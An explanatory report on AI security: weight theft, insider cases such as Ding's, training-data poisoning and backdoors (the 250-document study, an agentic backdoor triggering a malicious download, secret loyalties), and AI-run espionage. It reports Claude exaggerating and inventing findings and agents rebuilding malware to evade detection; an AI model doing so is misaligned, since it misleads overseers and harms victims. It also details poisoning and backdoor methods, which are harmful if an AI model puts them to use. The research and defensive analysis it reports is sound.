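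Limits on how much data can leave a server look more useful against a state, because they work whatever the thief plans to do with the model. Brown and colleagues discuss these limits but don't test them. They also suggest keeping the servers that hold the weights separate from those that send images and speech to users, so that a thief can't hide stolen weights in the larger traffic.

### The public record

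The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. The leaks of Meta's and Mistral's models presumably don't count because the report mentions leakage separately from theft. No theft of a frontier model's weights by a state appears to have come to light since then.

Criminals have reportedly stolen model weights in 2026, though not a frontier developer's. The Fireworks thieves reportedly copied incomplete weights from some customers, but Greig mentions only datasets and "other AI-related data". Extortionists also took an in-house model from a healthcare organisation. Nothing in either case suggests that a state was involved.

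Other break-ins show that outsiders can get past some of AI companies' defences, but not that they could have reached the weights. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 and obtained private information about its technology. The paper also describes how unauthorised users reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview through a contractor's access in April 2026, on the day Anthropic gave the model to a limited group. They could apparently use the model, which is different from having its weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also mentions an infiltration of Microsoft's email systems.

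### What CrowdStrike's 58% counts

The most widely quoted figure on state espionage in this area comes from CrowdStrike, which attributes more than 58% of state-sponsored targeted intrusions against the technology sector between April 2025 and March 2026 to groups linked to China. The title of its press release, *China Steals AI Capabilities It Can't Build*, makes a stronger claim than the figure does.

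The figure is weak evidence about AI developers because the sector is broad. It includes makers of computer hardware and chips, software companies, and IT services and consulting firms, according to the trade news site TechInformed. The full breakdown is 58.5% for China, 22% for North Korea, 14.6% for Iran and 4.9% for Russia. CrowdStrike's press release and blog post don't give the total number of intrusions. The four percentages match counts of 24, 9, 6 and 2, so the total could be as low as 41, although larger totals fit too.

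CrowdStrike also left out a North Korean group it calls Famous Chollima, because the group's many operations would have skewed the results. Its members get hired as remote IT workers, and it accounted for 47% of state-sponsored interactive intrusions against the sector, meaning those in which a person operates inside the victim's systems. If both figures count roughly the same kind of intrusion, including the group would reduce China's share to about 31% and raise North Korea's to about 59%. The exclusion was sensible because fraudulent employees are a different problem from spies who break in. But China's published share doesn't support the claim that it is behind most state-sponsored intrusions overall. The figure also excludes criminals, who carried out 65% of the interactive operations against technology companies.

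The evidence that these groups were after AI is also weaker than the publicity suggests. Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike said in the press release that "AI capabilities are the prize adversaries are after". The blog post calls them "likely a high-value target", which it infers from China's industrial policy. None of its examples names an AI developer as a victim. One group targeted mail systems in East and Southeast Asia that might give access to government communications. Another tried common passwords on accounts at more than 340 organisations in several sectors, and a third kept long-term access to North American technology companies.

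China's embassy in Washington denied the accusations and said China opposes hacking. CrowdStrike sells protection against these groups, so it gains from public concern about them, but its evidence of extensive Chinese espionage against technology companies is credible. Some of those operations may have sought model weights, though CrowdStrike's published examples don't show that any did.

### What the lack of a known theft tells us

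The lack of any publicly known theft is more reassuring if a theft would probably have become public. Suppose an analyst initially thinks there is a 20% chance that some state has stolen a frontier model's weights. If 80% of such thefts would have come to light by now, hearing of none should lower that estimate to about 5%. If only 20% would have, it should fall only to about 17%. These numbers are invented, but the second case looks more realistic. Copying a file leaves the original in place, RAND found that most state intrusions go on for years before anyone discovers them, and a state can run the stolen model where no outsider will see it.

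Developers may also lack the defences to catch a skilled intruder. Mehta relays a Financial Times report that security assessments place OpenAI and Anthropic at or below the third of RAND's five levels of protection, the level meant to stop criminals. These ratings describe vulnerability and aren't evidence that a theft has occurred. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic objects that RAND made the assessments without access to its internal systems, and that Reuters couldn't verify the Financial Times report.

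The distillation campaigns are better evidence against theft than the lack of public reports is. Alibaba and other developers went to great trouble to collect Claude's answers and hidden reasoning. A company with Claude's weights could have generated both on its own chips without risking a ban, so those developers very probably didn't have the weights of the models they were distilling. An intelligence agency could still have stolen a model for its own use and told no one.

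A state may also have decided that stealing weights wasn't worth the effort. Distillation doesn't require a break-in, and hiring a researcher can bring know-how that improves every later model. Stolen weights start to go out of date as soon as the developer releases something better, so an operation that takes a year to prepare might deliver a model that is no longer among the best, unless the intruders stay long enough to take its successor.

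Open models further reduce the incentive to steal weights. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* (2026) reports that researchers think China's embrace of openly published models is closing its gap with the United States. Anthropic says one of these models, Zhipu's GLM-5.3, has weak safeguards and hacking abilities in the same class as Mythos (Ahmed, *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*, 2026). If so, Chinese agencies can already run a capable hacking model without stealing one. *AI Security Priorities* warns that weight theft could erase "potentially years of technological advantage", but where the gap is already small, a thief would gain only months.

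That calculation could change because American developers are making distillation harder and US export rules now limit Chinese companies' use of overseas data centres. A stolen model would provide the results of training without the chips needed for it, so stealing weights becomes more attractive as these measures succeed.

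## What can employees and contractors take?

Depending on their job, employees and contractors can copy design documents, code or customer data, use unreleased models and, in a few cases, access model weights. When they leave, the company also can't take back what they have learned.

### Why insiders matter so much in AI

Much of what an AI developer owns is knowledge, and researchers who change jobs take with them what they know about which training methods worked and which expensive ones failed. This is mostly legal, because people can use their general skill and experience anywhere, and California, where several frontier developers are based, doesn't enforce most contracts that stop staff from joining a competitor. But US law does protect trade secrets, meaning information that is valuable because it is secret and that its owner has taken reasonable steps to protect. Court cases tend to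 be about copied files, because it is hard to separate a person's skill from the secrets they remember.

Researchers also need broad access. Someone trying to improve a model may have to read training code, the results of old experiments and the software that coordinates thousands of chips, and can't always say in advance which of these will matter. It may therefore be hard to tell whether someone who reads widely is stealing information or doing ordinary research.

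Developers also give access to people they have never met, through outside companies they hire to run servers and label data. Labeling includes writing and rating the answers that models learn from. About 50,000 people could use Anthropic's models through its human-feedback platforms, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). These people were vetted by the vendors rather than by Anthropic.

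### Leavers, recruits, bribed staff and impostors

The best-documented insider cases in AI involve employees who take files to a new job or a start-up. In August 2025, xAI, which develops the Grok models, sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, alleging that he had copied confidential files before accepting a job at OpenAI. A month later, xAI sued OpenAI, alleging that it had hired xAI staff to get the company's secrets, which OpenAI denied. A judge dismissed the claims against OpenAI in February 2026 but allowed xAI to revise them. A developer that loses secrets this way may find it much easier to sue the former employee than the company that benefited.

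A state can recruit an employee with money or an appeal to loyalty, or coerce one by threatening their relatives. That employee may stay in the job for years and copy only what the state asks for. No court appears to have convicted anyone of stealing from a frontier developer on a government's orders, but such insiders are the least likely to be caught.

Criminals who bribe staff usually want something they can use immediately. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, disclosed in May 2025 that criminals had paid some of its overseas support agents to copy customer data, then demanded $20 million from the company. Criminals could do the same to any company whose support staff can open customer records, including an online shop.

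Impostors get hired under a false identity, as many North Korean IT workers do. Typically, the worker applies for a remote job under an American's name, the employer sends a laptop to an American address, and an accomplice there keeps it switched on so the worker can control it from abroad. In July 2025 a US court sentenced Christina Chapman, who ran such a "laptop farm" from her home in Arizona, to eight and a half years in prison. Prosecutors said the scheme had deceived more than 300 American companies and earned over $17 million. Even a worker who only wants a salary has an employee's login, and can use it to steal data or give the login to someone else.

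### What Linwei Ding took from Google

Linwei Ding joined Google in 2019 and worked on the software that runs its AI data centres. The US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) alleges that he took files on the design of Google's own AI chips, the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer, and a custom network card. These files would help someone build a machine for training models, but they did not include a model's weights.

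Between May 2022 and May 2023, Ding copied text from internal documents into Apple Notes on his work laptop, saved the notes as PDFs, and uploaded them to his personal Google Cloud account. Google monitored some transfers, but this method helped him avoid immediate detection. The indictment counts more than 1,000 files. Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer's AI secrets case* gives the government's total as 1,255 documents and about 14,000 pages, while the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage* mentions more than 2,000 pages. The lower page count may cover only the pages that prosecutors treated as trade secrets.

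Weeks after the uploads began, a Chinese start-up called Rongshu offered to make Ding its chief technology officer for about $14,800 a month, plus a bonus and shares. By May 2023 he had founded his own company, Zhisuan, in China. He told investors that he was one of ten people in the world who could replicate Google's AI supercomputers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial*. He didn't tell Google about either company.

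Google noticed only in December 2023, when Ding uploaded more files while he was in China. According to the US Department of Justice, he told an investigator that he wanted a record of his own work, and he signed a statement that he had deleted every copy. He didn't mention the earlier files. Six days later he booked a one-way flight to Beijing, and on 26 December he resigned. On 29 December, Google learned that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as Zhisuan's chief executive. It cut off his access, searched his network history and found the uploads from 2022 and 2023. Security footage showed a colleague scanning Ding's badge at the office on three days when Ding was in China.

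Google's precautions were better than most companies'. It had guards, cameras and two-factor logins, and it restricted these documents to employees whose work involved them, including Ding. Google had records of his uploads, but 19 months passed between the first upload and the search that found it. If investigators had searched his full history when they first questioned him, they would have found the earlier files three weeks sooner, before he resigned.

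### How the case ended

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage. The espionage counts required proof that he intended or knew the theft would benefit the Chinese government. The judge, Vince Chhabria, had ruled earlier that prosecutors did not have to prove that the government sponsored the theft, according to Courthouse News.

Chhabria overturned the espionage convictions on 20 August but upheld the theft convictions, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The espionage convictions failed in large part because Ding had finished the main uploads by spring 2023, while the evidence that he hoped to work with Chinese state bodies came from that autumn. That evidence included his application to a government talent programme and his promise to help China reach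 international standards in computing power. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes Chhabria's conclusion that Ding had developed "an intent to make money off the Chinese government", which is different from intending to help it when he took the files.

Ding's lawyers said the files were personal notes to help him remember his work. Prosecutors proved the theft but, according to The Wire China, offered no evidence that he had forwarded the secrets to anybody. This is the best-known insider case in AI, and it shows how easily a trusted engineer can copy valuable documents, but it's weak evidence about how states recruit people.

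On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Other thieves have received much longer terms. Chenguang Gong, an engineer who took more than 3,600 files from a California company, got 46 months, according to the US Department of Justice. His files concerned missile detection, which probably explains much of the difference. But a year in prison may not deter someone who expects stolen designs to make a start-up valuable.

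Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October the US government imposed sanctions on Zhisuan and four entities connected with MiraclePlus, the start-up investor that had backed it. The sanctions law applies to foreigners who engage in or benefit from significant theft of American trade secrets, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). The government could therefore use it even though the espionage convictions had failed.

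### The contractors who reached Mythos Preview

Contractors can misuse a model without access to its weights. In April 2026, a few people at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform and obtained an API key. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of Anthropic's account, says the key worked for several models, including Mythos Preview. Anthropic had restricted that model to selected organisations because it was so good at hacking.

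The route stayed open for several weeks. For about two of them, it gave access to Mythos Preview without the filters that normally block dangerous biological requests. According to The Next Web, Anthropic learned of the problem from an outside tip, contained it within 90 minutes and closed the route the same day. The company reported that nobody had taken model weights, reached customer data or breached its core networks. Its own monitoring had apparently missed the access for weeks.

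This may be the incident journalists reported in April, in which an unauthorised group used Mythos Preview through a vendor. Anthropic said it had no evidence that the intrusion had spread beyond the vendor's system, according to Jungco's *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic's Mythos AI*.

Anthropic also acknowledges in its report that, before April 2026, a threat actor could probably have got a job at one of these vendors. The contractors' ordinary access had lacked the biological filters for 11 months. Anthropic reviewed the conversations and found no clearly concerning misuse, but the weakness was serious. A developer gains little from vetting its own recruits carefully if a stranger can get similar access by applying to a labelling company.

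### What the main controls cost

The most basic control is least access, which means giving people access only to what their current work requires. It suits model weights much better than algorithmic insights, since researchers often make progress by learning what another team tried. If a developer keeps each team's research separate, a thief can take less, but two teams may spend months repeating the same failed experiment. Least access also wouldn't have stopped Ding from taking documents he needed for his job.

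Two-person approval means a second employee must agree before anyone does something sensitive, such as copying weights. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic requires it for access to weights, limits how much data can leave its systems, and requires hourly logins for the most powerful cloud accounts. Anthropic withholds the caveats on six of the ten controls listed in its public report, so outsiders can't tell how completely it applies those six. Its current protections aren't meant to stop sophisticated insiders.

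The time lost to approval depends on how often people need it. If 1,000 researchers each make two requests a week and lose half an hour on each, the developer loses 1,000 hours a week, the working time of about 25 people. If only 20 people request access to the weights, the same rule takes 20 hours. Strict approval is therefore practical for weights but not for every document. Approval also works only if the second person takes it seriously, and the case of the colleague who scanned Ding's badge suggests that some people will break a security rule as a favour to a friend.

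Logging hardly slows anyone down, but somebody has to read the logs. Companies can reduce that work by focusing on a few events, such as a resignation, an undisclosed second job or a large upload to a personal account. The main drawback is a loss of trust. Researchers who think their employer reads every message may stop writing down half-formed ideas, or may leave.

Vetting works best against impostors. An employer can meet new staff in person, check their identity documents and hand them their laptops, though this makes remote hiring slower and more expensive. Vetting is much less effective against people who change after they are hired. Ding, for example, had worked at Google for three years before his first upload.

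### Suspicion of foreign-born staff

Many AI researchers in the United States were born abroad, and stricter security could turn into suspicion of those from China. Companies do have some reason to consider foreign ties, because China's talent programmes offer money to people who bring research home, and a government can more easily threaten an employee whose family lives under its control.

But nationality is a very poor way to find a thief. Suppose one in every 1,000 employees from a particular country would steal for its government, which is probably far too high an estimate. If a developer investigated all 500 of its employees from that country, there would still be a 61% chance that none of them was a thief. The developer would also have paid less attention to everyone else, including people who would take a bribe.

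American prosecutions give the objection some support. The Justice Department began its China Initiative in 2018 to counter economic espionage. MIT Technology Review found in 2021 that nearly 90% of the people charged under it were of Chinese heritage and that only about a quarter had been convicted. Neither figure proves bias, because the programme was about China and some defendants were abroad and could not be tried. The department ended the initiative in 2022, acknowledging that it had created a perception of bias.

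In April 2025, Chhabria said he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors wouldn't have brought the case against Ding if another country had been involved, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*. But in June 2026 he rejected Ding's claim that prosecutors had improperly excluded jurors of Chinese descent, Law360 reports. He also upheld the theft convictions.

Three signs exposed Ding: uploads to a personal account, a false record of where he was working and a company he hadn't disclosed. An employer can check for all of these without asking where anyone was born. This is fairer, and it also protects the employer, because researchers who leave after being treated as suspects take their knowledge with them.

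## Can attackers corrupt a model instead of stealing it?

Attackers can corrupt a model, and researchers have demonstrated several ways to do it. Outside the laboratory, attackers have altered AI software and published propaganda that they probably want models to absorb. But there is no public case of a state secretly making a leading model act against its users.

Attackers can corrupt a model by tampering with its training data, which is called poisoning. They often do this to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger they chose, such as an odd phrase. Stealing the weights would give them a copy of the model, but a backdoor gives them some control over the copies that everyone else uses.

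### Where an attacker can interfere

Developers first train a model on an enormous amount of text, much of it from the public web, in a stage called pretraining. In post-training, they use smaller, more carefully chosen datasets to teach the model to follow instructions, use tools and refuse dangerous requests. Fine-tuning is further training on a small dataset of this kind.

| Point of attack | Access needed | What the attacker gains |
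|---|---|---|
| Public training data | The ability to publish on the web | A chance to influence any model that trains on the text, with little control over the result |
| Fine-tuning data | Usually a job with the developer or a data supplier | More precise influence over one developer's model |
| Downloaded models | An account on a site that distributes models | A backdoor in every copy, or malware that runs when someone loads the file |
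| Documents an AI system retrieves | The ability to add or edit a page it searches | False answers on chosen subjects until someone removes the page |
| Training code and stored weights | Deep access to the developer's systems | Slower or worse training, or replacement of the whole model |

Poisoning public data can be cheap. Some datasets are lists of web addresses, so an attacker can buy an expired address and change what the trainer downloads from it. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of attacks, gives a cost of about $60 for poisoning 0.01% of LAION-400M, a large collection of captioned images.

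The online retailer doesn't train models, so it is more exposed through the documents its support agent retrieves. If the agent searches product reviews before answering questions, a competitor could post reviews falsely claiming that the manufacturer has recalled a kettle, and the agent might repeat the claim. The survey describes an attack that succeeded more than 90% of the time with five planted documents per question. Planted documents can also contain instructions for the agent, an attack called prompt injection. The retailer can delete false reviews without the retraining that a developer may need to repair a poisoned model.

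A company that downloads a model has to check for both malicious code in the model's files and a backdoor in its weights. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes the two. Malware scanners can look for the code, but a backdoor changes only the numbers that make up the weights, so there is no malicious code for a scanner to find.

Banerjee and Aarne (2026) write in *AI Integrity*, a report from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, that the most worrying attack on finished weights inside a developer is replacing them with a poisoned version. Crude changes to the weights are easier to notice because they quickly make the model worse.

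### The 250-document study

In October 2025, a team from Anthropic, the UK government's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute (the UK's national institute for AI) tested whether an attacker could corrupt a model with a fixed number of documents, however much data the model was trained on. Researchers had assumed that the attacker had to control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%, which would be an enormous amount of text for a large model.

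In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, each with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data. According to Anthropic, each poisoned document began with text from a real one, followed by the trigger `<SUDO>` and several hundred random tokens. A model that learned the backdoor would write normally until the trigger appeared, then produce gibberish.

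The team measured gibberish by its perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable. They counted the attack as a success if perplexity rose by more than 50 after the trigger. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200. The largest models trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest but needed no more poisoned documents. In the largest models, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

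Souly and colleagues found a similar pattern in fine-tuning. They trained an existing model to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. The attack's success depended far more on the number of poisoned examples than on the amount of clean data, even when they increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000.

Adding clean data therefore dilutes the poison less than one might expect. But the team tested a fairly harmless behaviour, producing gibberish, because they could measure it without further training. They didn't test whether the backdoor survived post-training, and in a separate experiment more clean training gradually weakened a backdoor. The result is far from showing that 250 web pages could make a frontier model spy for an attacker.

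### Getting the poison in and making it last

Souly and colleagues put the documents into the training data themselves. An outsider has to get them past the software that collects and filters web pages. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a comment on a public web page would get through. They simulated the comments instead of posting them. About 3.4% of pages had comment sections, the extraction software kept 71.9% of the comments, and 5.5% of the pages with those comments passed the filters:

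0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 random pages to get 250 comments into the data. Trying only pages with comment sections would reduce that number to about 6,300, though moderators would probably delete some comments. But the comments averaged fewer than 40 words, while the poisoned documents in the earlier study averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 comments might have much less effect.

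Graf and colleagues also trained small models on comments that favoured one company over a rival. The models learned the preference, but post-training removed more of it from the larger ones. A model with 65 million weights kept about 40% of the effect, and one with 709 million kept less than 15%.

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a much more dangerous backdoor, which made an agent download and run a program from the attacker's server. This could give the attacker control of the user's machine. The researchers poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data, or roughly 500,000 documents, and then turned the models into agents through post-training on clean data.

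They tried two triggers. One was a string of unusual punctuation that an attacker would have to put where the agent would read it. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could appear naturally on Anthropic's computers. The table gives the share of test prompts on which the finished agent issued the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts.

| Trigger | 0.6 billion weights | 1.7 billion weights | 4 billion weights |
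|---|---|---|---|
| File path | 13.1% | 51.9% | 92.7% |
| Unusual punctuation | 2.1% | 4.0% | 10.5% |

Without the trigger, the agents almost never issued the command, and they did about as well as unpoisoned agents on ordinary tasks. The most effective documents stated, in the style of a manual or a programmer's note, that the command went with the trigger, rather than showing an agent carrying out the attack. Hu and colleagues suggest that the model learns this as a fact, which clean post-training doesn't correct.

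The 92.7% figure depends on half a million documents and 32 attempts. With 2,500 documents and the punctuation trigger, the largest model issued the command on only 1.4% of prompts, and that result comes from a single training run. The team didn't test the file-path trigger with so few documents. A useful backdoor may therefore need far more than 250 documents. But the attack worked better as the models grew, and frontier models are much larger than the ones tested.

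### Are states the likeliest attackers?

In the long term, Banerjee and Aarne worry most about secret loyalties, where a model works for someone else's interests in many situations while appearing to serve its users. They think current models can't yet scheme well enough to do this, but may soon be able to.

Banerjee and Aarne think that states are the most likely to tamper with models, and that criminals can make money more easily by stealing data or demanding ransoms. A state that corrupted a widely used coding agent could put flaws into thousands of companies' software without breaking into each one. States also have money, zero-days and people they can place inside an AI developer, and they have sabotaged important technology before, including nuclear programmes and industrial control systems. The main deterrent is the damage to diplomatic relations if they are caught.

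Their reasoning about criminals is more convincing for secret loyalties than for backdoors like the one Hu and colleagues planted. A secret loyalty would benefit an attacker slowly and mostly through political influence, whereas a thief would value the control a backdoor gives over many people's computers. Insiders could also try to make a model secretly loyal to themselves. Banerjee and Aarne single out executives, who can often override security controls.

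A state would need a backdoor to activate in the right places and almost nowhere else. Using a rare phrase as the trigger limits accidental activation, but someone has to get that phrase into the model's input. An ordinary phrase would appear there without help, though it may also appear in the developer's tests. Microsoft found that part of a trigger is often enough to set off a backdoor, which makes accidental discovery more likely.

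Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, fine-tuned models to encourage extreme acts, such as political violence, when a user's views favoured a particular politician, rather than when a fixed trigger phrase appeared. The models did this in about 70% of suitable conversations and in at most 2.5% of similar ones where they were supposed to refuse. But the training set contained about 60,000 conversations, whereas a simple trigger took fewer than 1,000 examples. An attacker would also need access to the fine-tuning data.

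The planted behaviour must then survive later training. The malicious command survived in one experiment, but the preference for a company mostly faded in the other. Model size had opposite effects in the two experiments, and nobody has published a similar test on a frontier model. Developers also replace their models often, so the attacker may have to poison each new one.

Attackers can most easily deny responsibility when they post material on the public web, where anyone can be anonymous, but they have little control there over what a model learns. Recruiting an insider or breaking into a developer gives them more control but leaves more evidence. A secret loyalty built into a model also casts suspicion on whoever benefits from it, though a rival could plant one to frame them.

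States are the most plausible attackers to plant a secret loyalty in a model, but for now a state that wants access to American companies can get it more reliably with stolen credentials. In a separate essay, Banerjee argues that the most successful sabotage never becomes public, so the lack of known cases is only weakly reassuring, as it is for stolen weights.

### Cases outside the laboratory

The clearest case of a state tampering with AI software seems to have been motivated by money. On 17 June 2026, attackers altered more than 140 packages belonging to Mastra, a free framework for building AI agents. Microsoft (2026) attributed the attack "with high confidence" to Sapphire Sleet, a North Korean state group, because the servers and methods matched its earlier operations. CrowdStrike's *2026 Threat Hunting Report* (2026) also blamed a North Korean group. The attribution is fairly strong,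 although CrowdStrike published later and its press release gives no evidence. According to SecurityWeek's *North Korean Hackers Blamed for Mastra NPM Supply Chain Attack*, the malicious program targeted cryptocurrency extensions. Nothing suggests that it changed how any model behaved.

Banerjee and Aarne describe a 2025 case in which a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator apparently changed DeepSeek's R1 model by putting malicious text in public code repositories. They report that R1 trained on this text, which let users bypass its safeguards. The text's effect is hard to establish because DeepSeek hasn't published R1's training data and users found other ways around the safeguards.

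A model can also develop something like a secret loyalty by accident. In 2025, users noticed that xAI's Grok 4 sometimes looked up Elon Musk's opinions before answering controversial questions. According to *A research agenda for secret loyalties*, xAI said this was unintended and came from the model's knowledge of who had made it.

The largest suspected attempt to influence models is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that republish Russian state media and other pro-Kremlin material. It published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*. NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, found that chatbots echoed the network's claims a third of the time, according to the same article. In *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), DFRLab found the network's content in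 Common Crawl, a web archive that many developers use for training, and judged that the network is "almost certainly" meant to shape models' answers.

The evidence that it has worked is weaker. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025), a small study, found little sign of deliberate manipulation and argues that chatbots cite these sites when better information is scarce. A chatbot that searches the web can also cite a page it never trained on, which could explain the findings in *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026). The Pravda network's sympathies are obvious, but DFRLab calls its propaganda "state-adjacent", which is weaker than saying the Russian government runs the network.

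### What detection and records can do

A filter has to be extremely accurate to keep poison out of training data. If it catches 99.9% of poisoned documents, an attacker who needs 250 to get through must plant 250,000. That takes far more work and gives the developer more chances to notice, but 250,000 documents are still a tiny part of a frontier model's data. Attackers can also disguise the poison. Banerjee and Aarne cite an experiment in which a model acting as a filter failed to remove the poisoned examples even after researchers told it exactly how the attack worked.

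Checking the data can still work better than questioning the finished model. An AI monitor found many of Lamerton and Roger's poisoned conversations, though it was less precise when those conversations made up a smaller share of the data. Testers who could only talk to the models never found their loyalty to a particular politician until they knew which one. Even then, the best technique exposed it in only 17% of attempts.

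Someone who has the weights can scan them for backdoors. Microsoft's scanner prompts a model to repeat fragments of its training data, then looks for phrases that act like triggers. Microsoft tested it on models with 270 million to 14 billion weights and reports that it was effective, with few false alarms. It works best when the trigger always produces the same response. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a test of the scanner's basic idea on a backdoor triggered by obsessive talk about Harry Potter, in which only one of 512 sampled outputs related to the backdoor.

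In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors tested, without running the models. An attacker who knows the method can still defeat it. The retailer can't use any of these scanners, because its vendor keeps the weights.

Records of data origin are most useful after someone discovers a problem. If a developer has logged where and when it collected each document, it can identify which models were trained on data from a poisoned site and exclude that site next time. It can also store a digital fingerprint of each document to detect later changes. A fingerprint of the weights can confirm that customers are using the model the developer approved. But fingerprints can't show whether the original document was already poisoned or whether the approved model already had a backdoor.

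Hu and colleagues therefore recommend checking an agent's actions before they take effect. Whatever triggers their backdoor, the agent still has to run a command, and other software can block it or ask a person to approve it. These checks help much less against a model that does damage by giving slightly biased advice.

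## How far has AI raised attackers' skill?

AI has made attackers faster and lets one person do work that used to need a team. There is much less evidence that it has produced new kinds of attack. Researchers use "uplift" to mean how much more an attacker achieves with AI than without it.

Anthropic uses speed, scale and depth to judge how much AI helps attackers. Roughly, speed is how quickly an attack moves, scale is how many victims one operator can handle, and depth is how far the attacker gets into each victim's systems. Novelty should be considered separately because it affects how defenders should prepare. Familiar defences can stop a faster version of a familiar attack if they work quickly enough, but a new kind of attack may need a defence that nobody has built yet.

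The skill attackers gain from AI is hard to measure because nobody can repeat a real break-in without AI and compare the results. Investigators have to estimate how many people and how much time the same work would have needed before AI.

### The espionage campaign disclosed in November 2025

In March 2025, attackers were still copying and pasting from chatbot conversations to build malware or deceptive emails, according to Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, cited in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. Six months later, his team found a group that had handed most of an operation to AI agents.

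Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code, a tool that writes and runs software, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed only a handful of break-ins. If that means four or five, the success rate was about 15%.

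Anthropic estimates, based on the volume and timing of requests, that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. Claude mapped networks, looked for weak points, tested stolen credentials and sorted stolen data by its intelligence value. People chose the targets and approved the important steps, such as moving from scouting to attack and deciding what to take. In one example, Claude spent two to six hours extracting and sorting a database, while a person spent 5 to 20 minutes reviewing the results.

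That ratio accounts for much of the gain in scale. If each target needs 20 minutes of human attention for every four hours of machine work, one operator can keep 12 attacks going at once. Klein thought the campaign would have taken a team of about ten without AI.

The 80% to 90% figure leaves out a lot of human work. People first had to build the software that gave Claude its tasks and kept track of each attack, which Klein called the hardest part of the system. Claude also exaggerated its findings and sometimes made them up. It reported credentials that didn't work and presented public information as a discovery, so the operators had to check its claims.

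Many security specialists were unimpressed by Anthropic's report. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, complained that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, traces such as network addresses that other organisations can look for in their own systems. He also said the techniques were all off-the-shelf and that defenders could already detect them. One consultant quoted in The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* rated the report "90% Flex 10% Value". Murray (2025), in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, suggested that Claude's unreliability might explain why so few attacks succeeded.

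Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with partners, and its September 2026 report published some indicators for later cases. Beaumont was right about the techniques, and Anthropic says the group relied overwhelmingly on open-source tools. But this is evidence only against the campaign's novelty, because an attacker can use old tools and still work much faster or against more victims. The low success rate is hard to interpret, since nobody knows how many of the same organisations a human team would have breached. CyberScoop overstated the campaign's success when it wrote that Anthropic had claimed at least 30 breaches, since 30 was the number of targets.

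Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, raised a better objection. She credited Anthropic for disclosing the campaign but pointed out that outsiders didn't know which tasks AI had done faster than standard tools, or how often people had to intervene. Automated scanners, for example, existed long before language models. Anthropic has since published many more cases, but none includes that comparison.

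### Three operations from 2026

The Russian-speaking espionage group that broke into hotel WiFi companies ran the first of the 2026 operations. The group, which Anthropic calls GTG-20006, used AI to build malware, set up servers, send deceptive emails and organise hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. Its AI agents also checked whether security products detected its malware, and rebuilt the malware until it went undetected.

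Defenders have long relied on attackers having to spend time and money replacing malware once a security company identifies it and its customers block it. Anthropic argues that AI has shifted the burden back onto defenders, though it says only that attackers can "at least in theory" rebuild malware faster than defenders can respond. The argument also applies mainly to products that recognise known files. Products that look for suspicious behaviour, such as a program copying a whole mailbox, may still detect the rebuilt version.

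People still chose each of GTG-20006's targets and refined the agents' instructions. The group targeted more than 20 organisations and stole email from at least eight. It also stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority. Anthropic has strong evidence of how people and agents divided the work, but that evidence can't show how much the group would have stolen using its older methods.

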